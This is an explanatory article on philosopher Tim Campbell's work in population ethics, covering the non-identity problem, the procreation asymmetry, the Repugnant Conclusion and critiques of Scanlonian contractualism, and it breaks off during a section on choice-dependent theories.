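# Tim Campbell on population ethics, human extinction and the value of the long-term future

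## Who is Tim Campbell, and which problems does he work on?

Tim Campbell is a philosopher at the Institute for Futures Studies (IFFS), an independent research foundation in Stockholm. His main field is population ethics, the study of how to judge outcomes and choices that differ in who exists, how many exist and how well they live. Philosophers hardly discussed such questions before the 1970s. Derek Parfit (1942–2017), a British philosopher at Oxford, changed that. Part four of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) remains the usual starting point, and much of Campbell's work addresses problems that Parfit posed but did not solve.

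These problems bear on major practical questions. How bad human extinction would be depends a good deal on whether happy lives that never begin count as a loss, and population ethicists disagree about that. The same disagreement affects longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral priorities now.

### Career

Campbell defended his dissertation, "Personal Ontology and Bioethics", at Rutgers University in New Jersey in October 2015, according to *Tim Campbell*, his profile page at the institute. Personal ontology is the question of what kind of thing a person is. He had already worked on that question in 2010, when he and Jeff McMahan used cases of conjoined twins to argue against animalism, the view that each of us is identical to a human organism.

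On the same page, Campbell lists his topics as population ethics, personal identity and the evaluation of radically new kinds of experience, and he treats all three as parts of one subject, the evaluation of different possible futures. He wrote about the last topic with Julia Mosquera, a colleague at IFFS, in "Transformative Experience and the Shark Problem" (2020), a reply to the philosopher L. A. Paul. Paul argues that people cannot judge a future such as becoming a parent unless they have had an experience of that kind, because they cannot otherwise grasp what it would be like. She makes an exception for horrors such as being eaten by sharks, which anyone can know to be bad.

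Campbell and Mosquera reply with a long series of possible months, each containing one more second of intense pain than the month before and each otherwise unfamiliar. Paul's two claims together imply a border somewhere in the series. If it falls after 500,000 seconds, a person facing 500,000 seconds of agony has no idea whether that month is worse than one with a single second of it, while a person facing 500,001 seconds knows that it is. They argue that one second cannot make that difference, and that calling the border vague does not help. Paul therefore has to drop one of the claims, and the one about sharks is very hard to deny.

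Campbell often takes a few claims that each look acceptable and shows that they cannot all be true. He does this in a 2019 chapter on whom doctors should save, listed on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. Campbell argues that anyone who thinks doctors should save a 30-year-old ahead of a newborn, even when the newborn would gain twice as many healthy years, must reject at least one of three other claims that are more plausible.

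### The climate programme and after

His profile still lists his climate research as current work in an IFFS programme called Climate Ethics and Future Generations, but the programme ran from 2018 to 2024, according to the preface to its last volume of papers (Mosquera and Torpman 2024, *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations Vol. 6*). Gustaf Arrhenius, the director of IFFS and a population ethicist, led it with Krister Bykvist and Göran Duus-Otterström, and the Swedish foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond funded it. The programme included population ethics because climate policy affects which people will be born and how many, as well as how well they will live.

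Campbell held a post-doctoral position there. The Institute for Futures Studies' *2021 Report and Self-Evaluation of the Program Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021) describes several pieces of his work, two of them closer to social science than to pure philosophy. With Malcolm Fairbrother, Arrhenius and Bykvist, he surveyed people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China about policies to reduce global warming or public debt. Trust in politics influenced support more than worry about the problem did, because people with more trust expected the policies to work and were more willing to make sacrifices for others. Respondents who expected future generations to be richer were more willing to sacrifice for them, although economists often hold that we owe less to future people if they will be richer than we are.

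The other piece, written with Mosquera and the demographer Martin Kolk, is about the right to have children. Suppose every couple had three children who all grew up to do the same. Each generation would be 50% larger than the one before, and eight billion people would become about 460 billion in ten generations. People would have to stop having so many children long before then. So if everyone in the early generations uses a right to reproduce above replacement level, later generations cannot have the same right. In the version published in 2025, the three authors derive two constraints on any universal right to procreate from this argument.

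The Institute for Futures Studies' *The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research* lists Campbell as a member of a group studying the long-term future of civilization from 2023 to 2025. The group's topics range from the management of outer space to the identity of emulated minds, which are minds copied onto computers. His 2025 publications reflect both old and new interests: the article on procreation, two articles on whether we have reason to create happy people, and a survey of the idea that some period might be the "hinge of history".

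### The edited books

Campbell has probably reached more readers as an editor than as an author. He, McMahan, James Goodrich and Ketan Ramakrishnan edited two of three planned volumes in Parfit's honour for Oxford University Press. *Principles and Persons* (2021) covers personal identity, well-being, attitudes to time and the theory of right action. *Ethics and Existence* (2022) contains twenty new essays on population ethics.

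*The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics* (2022), which he edited with Arrhenius, Bykvist and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, is a guide to the whole field. Contributors discuss ways out of the standard paradoxes in the first part, question the assumptions that generate them in the middle part, and apply the theories to matters such as disability and overpopulation in the last. Arrhenius warns against expecting a coherent message from the book in an Institute for Futures Studies interview with two of the editors, also titled *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*. The contributors disagree with one another, so a view in the book can't be attributed to Campbell just because he helped edit it.

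Campbell comments on Parfit in *New book to further the legacy of Derek Parfit*, an Institute for Futures Studies news item about *Ethics and Existence*. He stresses the discovery that every general theory of which populations are better seems to have some implication that is very hard to believe. Many specialists now think that no theory avoids this problem, and Campbell calls the situation "fascinating but also troubling". He also describes, without arguing for it, a line of thought that Parfit's questions invite. Most of the sentient beings who will ever live probably lie in the future, perhaps in astronomical numbers, so it is natural to infer that almost all of the world's potential value lies there too.

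### The basic problems, with numbers

These problems are easier to follow with invented welfare scores. A life worth living has a positive score, a life so bad that it would be better not to live it has a negative score, and a life that is neither has a score of zero. Nobody can measure lives this precisely, but the problems do not depend on our being able to.

Suppose a woman can conceive now or wait three months. If she conceives now, she will have Ada, whose life will be hard but worth living, at a welfare level of 30. If she waits, she will have a different child, Ben, whose life will go very well, at a welfare level of 80. Most people think she ought to wait. But if she has Ada, it is hard to say whom she has harmed, because Ada has a life worth living and would otherwise have had none, and Ben never exists. The **non-identity problem** is the difficulty of explaining what is wrong with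 a choice that creates people with poor but worthwhile lives who would otherwise never have existed.

The problem grows with the scale of the choice. In the Institute for Futures Studies interview, Arrhenius imagines a generation that carelessly wastes resources, so that everyone in the future has a life barely worth living. If it had been careful, the same number of people would have had fantastic lives, but they would have been different people, because the policy changes who meets whom and when they have children. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which says people may do as they like as long as they harm no one else, appears to permit the waste. Finneron-Burns points out that people could use the same reasoning to excuse inaction on climate change.

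A **person-affecting view** holds that an outcome can be worse, or an act wrong, only if it is worse for or wrongs some particular person. This view has trouble with Ada and Ben, because it is hard to identify anyone who is wronged or made worse off. An **impersonal view** allows outcomes to be better or worse without being better or worse for anyone in particular, so its supporters can simply say that 80 is better than 30. This is an advantage, but the view also makes people look like containers for welfare, and many philosophers think ethics should be about doing right *by* people. In *Personal Identity and Impersonal Ethics* (2021), Campbell takes up Parfit's suggestion that the correct account of what persons are favours the impersonal view.

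In a different case, a couple chooses between having a child and having none. If the child would be miserable, at −50, nearly everyone agrees they have a strong reason not to have it. If the child would be happy, at +50, many people think this by itself gives them no reason to have it. The **procreation asymmetry** is the view that we have reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones just because they would be happy. Abstracts of Campbell's articles on PhilPeople also use a weaker version, that it is wrong to create the miserable child but permissible not to create the happy one. Someone could accept the weaker version and still think the couple has *some* reason to create the happy child, just not enough to make it a duty.

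A person-affecting view easily explains half of the asymmetry, because if the couple does not have the happy child, nobody misses out. The other half is harder to explain, because saying that the miserable child is worse off than if it had never existed apparently requires comparing its life with a state in which it does not exist and so has no welfare at all. According to the Institute for Futures Studies report, Bykvist and Campbell defend one way around this, which is that an act can harm or benefit someone without making that person worse or better off than they would otherwise have been.

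The **total view** holds that, other things equal, the better outcome is the one with the greater sum of welfare. This is incompatible with the asymmetry. The miserable child lowers the sum by 50 and the happy child raises it by 50, so if the one counts against having a child, the other counts just as much in favour. The total view also handles the case of Ada and Ben easily. Its best-known difficulty is what Parfit called the **Repugnant Conclusion**, that for any population with very good lives there is a better, much larger one whose lives are barely worth living. For example, ten billion people at 100 have a total of one trillion. Two trillion people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of two trillion, so the total view ranks them higher.

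Giving up the total view is not enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, as Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) explain in *The Repugnant Conclusion*. A well-known argument of Parfit's shows why. It starts with ten people at welfare level 100. Adding ten others at 40, with lives well worth living, doesn't seem to make things worse if the original ten lose nothing. Raising the total a little and sharing it equally, so that all twenty are at 75, then looks like an improvement, since it brings both more welfare and more equality. So twenty people at 75 seem better than ten at 100. Repeating these steps often enough leads to an enormous population at 1. None of the steps relies on maximizing total welfare. To reject the conclusion, one has to say that adding the extra people was bad, that evening out welfare was no improvement, or that "better than" does not carry over from step to step.

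Taking the average welfare instead of the sum does not fully avoid the problem either. Suppose that 100 billion people have already lived, at an average of −10. (This is a gloomy view of history, but the example only has to be possible.) If we add ten billion people at 90, the average over all lives ever lived is about −0.9. If we add a trillion people at 1, it is exactly zero. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the trillion lives barely worth living.

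Parfit's last attempt at a solution relied on imprecision. The best things in life, such as great art, science and love, might have a special value that a vast population with only small pleasures would lack, and that we could not weigh exactly against equality or total welfare. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, a chapter in *Ethics and Existence*, Arrhenius (2022) doubts that this works, because lives barely worth living might contain some of the best things, either spread very thinly or cancelled out by terrible agony.

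Campbell is one of the 29 signatories of *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a short statement by Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021). The signatories do not say that the Repugnant Conclusion is true, but they agree that a theory is not inadequate merely because it implies the conclusion, and that avoiding it should no longer be the central aim of population ethics.

Their reasons differ. Some think our intuitions fail with such huge numbers, or that we wrongly picture a life barely worth living as a bad one. Others think the case could never arise in practice, or that the notion of a life worth living is too unclear to support the objection. Each signatory accepts at least one of the statement's arguments, and some reject others, so we can't tell from Campbell's signature which of them persuaded him. Signing doesn't make him a supporter of the total view either,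 but it does commit him to not dismissing that view, or its claim that losing a vast happy future would be a vast loss, on the basis of this objection alone.

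## Does it matter morally which people will exist?

When the woman in the earlier example chooses between conceiving now and waiting three months, she determines whether her child will be Ada, at 30, or Ben, at 80. Parfit thought the child's identity makes no moral difference, so that she has just as much reason to wait as a woman who could improve the same child's level from 30 to 80 by waiting. Anyone with a person-affecting view finds this hard to accept, because not waiting would make someone worse off only in the same-child case.

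Campbell has approached the question through metaphysics, by asking whether the right account of what persons are supports Parfit. He has also approached it by testing contractualism, a moral theory built around the objections that individuals can raise.

### What persons are

Most of us believe that any future person must be either us or someone else. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, compared this with beliefs about what makes something a person. Most people now think that being a person, as opposed to a mere animal, is just a matter of having certain properties, such as rationality, that come in degrees. Perhaps being the *same* person over time is like that too.

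Parfit developed the idea into the **Reductionist View**, on which a person's existence, and her identity over time, just consist in more particular facts about physical and mental events and the relations between them. He compared people to nations. A nation exists because certain people live together in certain ways on some territory, and it is nothing over and above that. According to the abstract of Campbell's chapter on PhilPeople, the particular facts are also impersonal, because they do not presuppose or entail that any person exists. In principle we could describe a pain, a later memory of it and the brain in which both occurred without mentioning anyone who had them.

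Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that if the Reductionist View is true, it is more plausible for morality to focus on experiences than on the persons who have them. He was responding to John Rawls's complaint that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. A patient may reasonably put up with pain at the dentist's today to avoid worse pain next year, but if someone else gets the benefit, nothing makes up for the patient's loss. Parfit answered that the unity of a single life is less deep than we suppose. If a life is unified only by connections among experiences, which can be strong or weak, then the boundaries between lives also matter less, and it becomes easier to accept a morality based only on how much good and bad there is.

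Campbell's "Personal Identity and Impersonal Ethics" is about this inference, which philosophers have debated since the 1980s. Its weak point is the last step. A friendship consists in how two people feel about and treat each other, and nobody thinks friendship matters less because of this. A Reductionist could likewise hold that persons matter as much as they always did, and that we have only learned what they consist in. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, rejected Parfit's case for a more impersonal ethics, including the practical conclusions Parfit drew from Reductionism. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, also thinks Parfit is wrong to move from his account of identity to impersonal consequentialism, on which only the value of outcomes counts. On the other side, Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, offers new arguments in Parfit's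 spirit that identity is unimportant in morality, focusing on population ethics in particular.

One way to repair the inference is to appeal to borderline cases. Parfit imagined surgeons who replace more and more of a person's cells until the result is a replica of somebody else. If the Reductionist View is true, then in some of the cases in the middle we can only stipulate whether this is still the same person. Our obligations surely can't depend on a stipulation, so perhaps they can't depend on identity.

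This argument seems too quick when applied to the non-identity problem. Ada and Ben would grow from different eggs and sperm and share no memories, so they are clearly different people, whatever we think about the surgeons' patient. The Reductionist View is also mainly about what unites one life over time, while a person-affecting theorist needs a claim about whether it matters that different people would exist in different possible futures. Reductionism may make that claim look less natural, but refuting it would take a further moral premise.

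### Biting the bullet

Another response to the non-identity problem is to accept the conclusion that seemed absurd, that the act is not wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* lists this first among the proposed solutions. The argument is that having Ada makes nobody worse off, and that an act which makes nobody worse off is not wrong. Both premises have some appeal, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of them.

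However, the same reasoning also excuses the careless generation that wastes its successors' resources. Even David Boonin, who defended the response in a 2014 book, admits that he shares the intuition he thinks we should give up.

Campbell's working paper "The Bullet-Biting Response to the Non-Identity Problem" appeared in Bowman and Berndt Rasmussen's *Studies on climate ethics and future generations vol 1* (2019). Bullet-biters accept that a choice like the careless generation's is permissible. Campbell rejects this conclusion in "Scanlonian Contractualism and Future Generations" (2023), written with Emil Andersson and Gustaf Arrhenius. They hold that no acceptable morality permits such a choice, and they use that claim to argue against Scanlon's contractualism, one of the most influential moral theories of the last forty years.

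### Contractualism and the two futures

T. M. Scanlon's theory is that an act is right if, and because, it is permitted by a principle that no one could reasonably reject. He intends the theory to cover only what people owe to each other, which is one part of morality. Under its **Individual Reasons Restriction**, a person can reasonably reject a principle only for personal reasons, meaning reasons that refer only to what happens to that person when others act as the principle allows. No one can reject a principle because it makes the world worse overall, and several people cannot combine their objections into a stronger one.

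Scanlon's best-known example shows why he wants the restriction. Equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him painful electric shocks. We can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that a great many people are watching. If we added up the viewers' disappointment, it would outweigh Jones's agony once there were enough viewers. Under the restriction, we compare Jones's objection with each viewer's, one at a time, and his is stronger however many viewers there are. Scanlon thinks this feature makes his theory a clear alternative to utilitarianism.

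In another example with invented numbers, we must choose between two futures. In A, ten people live at welfare level 90. In B, ten different people live at level 5. Andersson, Arrhenius and Campbell think it obvious that we ought to choose A, and this follows from a principle they call **Normative Egalitarian Dominance**. It applies when two populations are the same size, everyone in the first is equally well off, and everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second. It is then wrong to choose the second, other things being equal. These other things include promises, great sacrifices by the person choosing, and values other than welfare, such as cultural diversity.

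They consider two doubts about the principle. The first is that if the people in B were also very well off, choosing A might seem admirable but optional, like running into a burning house to save someone. They answer that such rescues are optional because they put the rescuer at risk, whereas choosing A involves no sacrifice. Anyone still unconvinced can limit the principle to cases where the lives in B are barely worth living, which is enough for the argument against Scanlon. The second doubt is that one of the two options might count as merely letting something happen. They reply that we can describe both options as actions, or add a third option, doing nothing, whose results are so terrible that nobody may choose it.

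Scanlon's theory has trouble even with this easy case. For B to be wrong, somebody must have a strong enough personal reason to reject a principle that permits it. The ten people in B have lives worth living, and their only alternative was never to exist, so B doesn't make them worse off. If we choose B, the ten people in A never exist, and nobody else has anything at stake. Since nobody has a reason to reject the principle, the theory doesn't imply that choosing B is wrong. (One sentence in the paper's version of this argument swaps A and B, but the argument is clear.)

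Scanlon's position has shifted. In 1982 he admitted that it was unclear how his theory could handle people who would not have existed without the acts that made their conditions worse. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) he treated the problem as a question about when we have wronged someone, not about who can be wronged, which leaves open whether choosing B wrongs the people in it. In 2021 he suggested that the relevant objections might belong to anyone who occupies a certain position, whoever that turns out to be. He did not find it obvious that people in the position of the B-people had no objection, but he said he had no worked-out view.

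### Kumar's standpoints

Rahul Kumar had already developed a view of this kind. He thinks we owe things to people as occupants of **standpoints**, where a standpoint is a cluster of morally significant characteristics and interests that different individuals could have. A couple planning a pregnancy owe consideration to whoever will be their child. In our example, the standpoint "her child" is at 30 if the woman conceives now and at 80 if she waits, so it loses 50 if she doesn't wait. It doesn't matter that Ada would occupy it in one case and Ben in the other.

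Andersson, Arrhenius and Campbell try to turn this into a rule for whole populations. Their first version, SC1, pairs every standpoint in A with exactly one in B. If every standpoint is better off in A, A is the right choice. With our numbers, ten standpoints would each be 85 worse off in B, so A is the right choice under SC1.

SC2 is closer to Kumar's remark that we should look for the principle that is most acceptable to the person to whom it is least acceptable. Under SC2, we consider only the standpoints with the most to lose and choose whatever is better for them. All ten have 85 to lose, so SC2 also favours A.

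The problems begin when the numbers of people differ. Parfit says in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* that these cases raise the hardest questions. Suppose the alternative to A is Z, with a thousand people at 1. The total is 900 in A and 1,000 in Z. The three authors want a contractualism that does not require us to choose Z. They call this requirement to choose Z the Normative Repugnant Conclusion. SC1 does not apply here, because we can't pair ten standpoints one to one with a thousand.

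SC3 gets round this by ignoring every standpoint that exists in only one of the populations. If A's ten standpoints also exist in Z, they each lose 89 there, and A is right. But which standpoints exist in both? Let B now be ten people at 50, and let the alternative be a larger population made up of C, ten people at 60, and D, ten people at 5. If the B-standpoints are the C-standpoints, each gains 10 from the larger population, and SC3 favours it. If they are the D-standpoints, each loses 45, and SC3 favours B. (The authors think B wins if even some of the B-standpoints match D-standpoints. Strictly, SC3 then gives no verdict, because some standpoints gain while others lose.)

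The authors find it counterintuitive to choose the larger population. Not everyone will agree, since with these numbers its total is 650 rather than 500, and every life in it is worth living. Their objection is still a good one, because the right choice shouldn't depend on a matching that we could do either way. In the couple's case, we can match the possible children by their role as *their child*. No such role connects a particular inhabitant of B with one in C or D, and the authors see no non-arbitrary way to match them.

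SC4 stipulates that the smaller population is matched with the worst-off standpoints in the larger one. It ignores the rest, so B is matched with D and B is right. SC2 gives the same answer. But Kumar holds that it is morally irrelevant which particular individual exists, and he offers no sharp criterion for when two people occupy the same standpoint. His idea therefore doesn't support a rule that simply pairs people with the worst-off.

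It also gives terrible results when lives are bad. Suppose E contains one person at −100, and F contains a million people at −99. SC2 and SC4 let us match the person in E with someone in F, who is better off by 1, and ignore the other 999,999. The two rules therefore imply that F is the right choice. If everyone in F were at −100 as well, they would permit either choice.

### Ways of counting the rest

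The obvious remedy is to count the extra people. A standpoint that exists in only one population could count as losing something if it exists with negative welfare, or if it fails to exist when it would have had positive welfare. The million people in F then have plenty to object to, but so do the people missing from A. If we choose Z over A, ten standpoints lose 89 each, for a total of 890. If we choose A, 990 standpoints each lose a life with welfare 1, for a total of 990. Adding up the losses therefore favors Z, and the authors conclude that contractualists who take this approach face all the aggregation problems of impersonal theories.

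A contractualist might try to count the extra standpoints without adding up losses, and let the largest single loss decide, but this brings back the matching problem. A still beats Z, because a loss of 89 is greater than a loss of 1. But E beats F only if the person in E shares a standpoint with someone in F. In that case, each extra person in F has a complaint of 99, while the person in E would gain only 1 from the choice of F. If they don't share a standpoint, the complaints are 100 against 99, and we have to create the million.

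The three authors also consider "elastic" standpoints, a reading of Kumar that they credit to Per Algander. On this reading, there might be just one standpoint, "future person", which any number of people can occupy. We then need a way to measure how well off that standpoint is. If we use the total welfare of its occupants, Z is better than A (1,000 to 900). If we use the average, F is better than E (−99 to −100), which the authors call crazy. The familiar problems of population ethics now arise within a standpoint instead of between standpoints, and they are no easier to solve.

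### Handing the problem to another part of morality

Scanlon discussed a different response in 2021. He could concede that his theory doesn't explain what is wrong with choosing B, because the problem lies outside what we owe to each other. Choosing B would be wrong simply because it makes things go much worse. Contractualism would then cover only part of morality, with consequentialist reasons covering the rest.

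Andersson, Arrhenius and Campbell object that the consequentialist reasons also apply when the same people will exist whatever we do. They see no reason to believe that the fact that one outcome is much worse than another counts only when different people would exist. If it counts in both cases, the viewers' combined welfare can outweigh saving Jones. Suppose saving him is worth 80 points of welfare, and his personal claim on us adds the equivalent of another 1,000. If each viewer gets one point from uninterrupted football, 1,081 viewers are enough to outweigh him, and giving his claim more weight would only raise the number needed.

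This argument assumes that we can weigh the two kinds of reason against each other. A pluralist could reject that assumption and give personal claims absolute priority, so that the value of outcomes matters only when nobody has a personal objection. This view protects Jones and also implies that choosing B is wrong in the original case. But real choices about future generations nearly always make somebody worse off. If choosing A over B lowered the welfare of one person alive today by a single point, only that person would have a personal objection, and we would have to choose B. This would be a poor theory for climate policy, where the people who bear the burden of cutting emissions are alive now.

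### How much of contractualism is in trouble

The argument is strongest against Scanlon's theory as he usually presents it, combined with Kumar's way of extending it. Other social contract theories need not have the same problem. The Institute for Futures Studies' 2019 *Report and Self-Evaluation of the Program Climate Ethics and Future Generations* defines such theories broadly, as those on which morality comes from an actual or hypothetical agreement. If the parties to the agreement don't know which of the future people they will be, and may add up benefits and losses, they can easily prefer A to B. They would still have to decide how to treat the chance of never existing, which is a separate problem.

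The argument also does not refute every theory that starts from individuals. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham defends a person-affecting view that matches people across populations and aims to solve the non-identity problem while avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. He can build the matching directly into his theory, whereas Kumar needs it to follow from what people owe one another. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) makes our reasons depend wholly on what speaks for or against an act from particular individuals' points of view. This resembles Scanlon's view but does not itself rule out adding up what different individuals have at stake. In *A Deontological Approach to Future Consequences*, Gardner defends harm-based reasons to protect future people by distinguishing causal from non-causal consequences, without relying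 on principles that no one could reject.

Scanlon's own theory may also be able to explain a little more than the three authors allow. They assume that the people in B have a complaint only if B leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A contractualist could say instead that a life at 5 lacks things everyone is entitled to, whatever the alternative was. This would explain the weaker version of Normative Egalitarian Dominance, which is limited to lives barely worth living. It would not explain the full principle, which also forbids choosing ten people at 89 over ten others at 90, because people at 89 presumably have everything they are entitled to. But people at 5 would have a complaint even if the only alternative were an empty world, and the contractualist would then have to explain why creating them isn't wrong despite their complaint, given that their lives are worth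 living.

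## Is there a moral reason to create happy people?

The procreation asymmetry is appealing partly because it explains why ordinary people have no duty to keep having children who would enjoy their lives. Its rationale is also attractive, since a happy child who never exists cannot complain that we failed to create it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley finds this thought deeply appealing but incomplete. The asymmetry alone doesn't tell us what to do when we could create several people, or when a new person would benefit or harm people who already exist.

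The intuition may be less common than philosophers suppose. In *The Parent Trap*, Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) mention an experiment by Dean Spears in which most participants reported intuitions contrary to the asymmetry. The philosopher Jonas Aaron disputes that the experiment tested the asymmetry properly. *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry* (2024) repeats Richard Yetter Chappell's point that most of us see no *obligation* to create happy people but find it plausible that we have at least some reason to. If he is right, common opinion supports only the weaker version of the asymmetry, which concerns what is permissible.

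Each half seems obviously true to many people, but philosophers have worried that the two are inconsistent, as *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* observes. Whatever explains one half tends to undermine the other. If a couple has no reason to create a happy child because that child doesn't exist, then a couple who avoid creating a miserable child had no reason to do so, since that child doesn't exist either. If the prospect of misery counts whether or not the child ever exists, the prospect of happiness ought to count too. The case of Ada and Ben also remains a problem. If the woman has no reason to create either of them rather than nobody, it is unclear why she has a reason to create Ben rather than Ada.

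### Could it be worse for someone never to exist?

Ingmar Persson argues in *Inclusive Ethics* (2017), from premises he calls "incontestable", that never existing is worse for a possible person than having a good life. If he is right, we can have a reason to create happy people for their own sake. The claim sounds paradoxical because if Ben's mother never conceives him, there is no Ben to miss out. Persson thinks that there is, in a special sense, somebody who misses out, a **merely possible being** that has never existed and never will. Nothing is good or bad for such a being, and Persson holds that this is worse for it than a life that is good overall.

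Krister Bykvist and Campbell contest nearly all of Persson's argument in "Persson's Merely Possible Persons", a paper in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations Vol. 2* (2020). They first fix a problem with its wording. Persson compares the fact that nothing is good or bad for a being with the fact that things are good for it, but these can't both be facts. Bykvist and Campbell instead compare two possible states of affairs, existing and not existing, and Persson told them he accepts the change. The revised argument is that never existing is neither good nor bad for a merely possible being, and that anything neither good nor bad for someone is worse for them than something good.

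This version is valid, but it treats being neither good nor bad as a point on the scale of welfare. A lake at zero degrees is colder than a lake at ten. The number seven is neither hot nor cold, but it isn't colder than either lake, because it has no temperature. Similarly, the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 arguably has no value for anyone, not even neutral value. Persson's argument requires never existing to have neutral value for a person, and he hasn't ruled out that it has no value for them at all.

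Bykvist and Campbell also doubt that there are any merely possible beings. Persson infers that there are from the fact that new beings could begin to exist. But the fact that the pope could have two children doesn't imply that there are, in any sense, two papal children who happen not to exist. The inference would be valid given the Barcan formula, a principle of modal logic that lets us move from "there could be something of a certain kind" to "there is something that could be of that kind". But the formula is controversial, and Persson told them he was not relying on it.

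Even if there are merely possible beings, it is unclear how they help explain what would have been better for actual people. Imagine Tommy, who is born with a painful and fatal condition and lives in agony for a few months. Persson wants to say that never existing would have been better for Tommy. If Tommy had not existed, would one of the merely possible beings have been Tommy? If so, something with no location and no causal powers could have been a baby, which is hard to believe. If not, Tommy would not have been better off. In conversation Persson seemed to prefer the second answer.

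Persson supports his claim with an analogy to infants born without the parts of the brain that produce consciousness. He thinks that nothing is good or bad for these infants, yet that their condition is surely worse for them than a good conscious life. Bykvist and Campbell reply that such an infant is at least a living animal, and so a better candidate for neutral welfare than something that is only possibly an animal. They aren't sure about the infant either. If each of us is essentially a conscious being, then doctors who supplied the missing brain parts would bring someone new into existence, and it isn't clear that the infant would be better off.

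None of this commits Bykvist and Campbell to the asymmetry. Since they think a life can be good or bad for someone without any comparison to never existing, they can say that Tommy's life was bad for him, and that this is a reason not to create him. Persson objects that reasons of this kind disappear if the person is never created. Suppose we can either create A, who would have a good life, or benefit B, who will exist anyway. If we benefit B, then A never exists and has no claim on us, so the reason to create A is gone. Bykvist and Campbell answer that the reason can be the conditional fact that if we created A, someone would have a good life, which is true whatever we choose.

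Their view applies equally to happy and miserable lives, and they say explicitly that we can have a reason to create someone because her life would be good for her. A defender of the asymmetry could accept what they say about Tommy, but would then need to justify ignoring the happy cases. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, takes the middle position that there is a reason to create well-off people, but a weaker one than the reason not to create people who are equally badly off.

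### Reasons that depend on a person's existing

Johann Frick tries to justify the asymmetry in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). He thinks this has been difficult because people tend to treat well-being as something to promote. In his view, our reasons to make people well off are conditional on their existing, and he compares them to reasons to keep promises. If you promise to help a friend move house, you have a reason to help, but you have no reason to make promises just so that more promises are kept. You do have a reason not to make a promise you know you will break.

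Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones but argue that it relies on a further asymmetry, which Frick leaves unexplained. A preprint in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations Vol. 4* (2021) gives the argument in detail. The argument starts from Frick's idea of a **bearer-regarding reason**, a reason that comes from a particular person and not from the value of a state of the world. If we can have such a reason only when the person exists, that would explain why we have none to create a happy child.

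The reason not to create a miserable child must hold even if the child never exists. Otherwise, anyone who acted on it by not having the child would not have had the reason. Frick accepts this in an endnote, where he says we can have a reason, regarding a certain person, not to bring about a world where she exists, even if she doesn't exist in ours. So some bearer-regarding reasons don't depend on the bearer's existence after all. Bykvist and Campbell find no explanation in Frick's paper of why one of these couldn't be a reason to create a happy person, and they conclude that he has reaffirmed the asymmetry without explaining it.

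Frick generalizes from promises to the idea of a normative standard, which gives us reason to avoid situations where we would fail it but no reason to seek out situations where we would meet it. But he concedes that applying this directly to procreation would beg the question without an independent argument that happy lives give us no reason to create them. Aaron (2022) also questions such analogies in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*. *Against Conditional Beneficence* says Frick's paper is widely regarded as the best existing defence of the asymmetry, but argues that he equivocates between two distinctions when he contrasts bearer-regarding reasons with others.

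Frick also puts his view as a rule, the **Threshold Requirement**: we have a reason to see to it that, if we create a person, her life is worth living. If her life is bound to be miserable, the only way to comply is not to create her, which gives us half of the asymmetry. (The rule also counts against creating someone whose life would be exactly neutral, but changing "worth living" to "at least neutral" fixes that.)

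The rule doesn't imply that we have a reason to create happy people, but the other half, that we have no such reason, doesn't follow. Similarly, a speed limit doesn't require anyone to drive, but that doesn't show that nobody has a reason to. Frick can't add that the rule is the only relevant reason to do with well-being, because he needs other such reasons to deal with Ada and Ben.

The rule also implies that we have strong reason to create a happy child and strong reason to create nobody, since either choice complies with it. The reason has to be strong because it is supposed to explain why we shouldn't create miserable people. But the original thought was that we have no positive reason to create a happy child. Bykvist and Campbell suggest restricting the rule to cases where we could fail to comply. This removes the implication, but the rule then doesn't apply to happy children, so it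 still can't show that there is no reason to create one.

Frick's treatment of Ada and Ben leads to the same difficulty. He says that anyone who creates a person has reason to want that person's life to be as good as a life could be, even if nobody could bring this about. Ben's life, at 80, is closer to this than Ada's, at 30. But there may be no best possible life. Even if there is one, at 100 say, the idea has a strange result. If falling short of 100 is a reason for regret, a couple who could have a child with a life at 95 will have something to regret if they have the child and nothing if they don't. This looks like a reason not to have a child whose life would be wonderful.

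Frick could instead say that we would have more reason to be glad about Ben's life than about Ada's, which gives the right answer in their case. But if we would have reason to be glad about a happy child, that looks like a reason to have one. To avoid this result, Frick would have to say that reasons for regret bear on whether to create someone but reasons for gladness do not, which restates the asymmetry.

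How damaging these objections are depends on what we want from an explanation. Someone who finds the asymmetry obvious can treat it as basic and take its likeness to promises as a sign that it is not an anomaly. The objections don't undermine that position, but they make it hard to use Frick's theory to persuade anyone who doubts the asymmetry.

### The Parent Trap

Another strategy is to adopt a **choice-dependent theory**, on which whether an act is permissible depends in some way on whether the agent performs it. The main example is **moral actualism**, which says that an act is permissible if and only if no alternative would be better for actual people, including future people who will in fact exist. If a couple has a miserable child, the child is actual, and existing is worse for the child than never existing. If they decline to have a happy child, no actual person is worse off.

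Even here, moral actualism has the strange consequence that if the couple avoids having the miserable child, having it *would have been* permissible, because that child is not actual. Caspar Hare therefore proposed judging each act by how good its outcome is for the people who would exist if we performed it. Jack Spencer's theory combines the two tests. Campbell and Patrick Kaczmarek, a philosopher at St Andrews, argue that all these theories go wrong in the same case.

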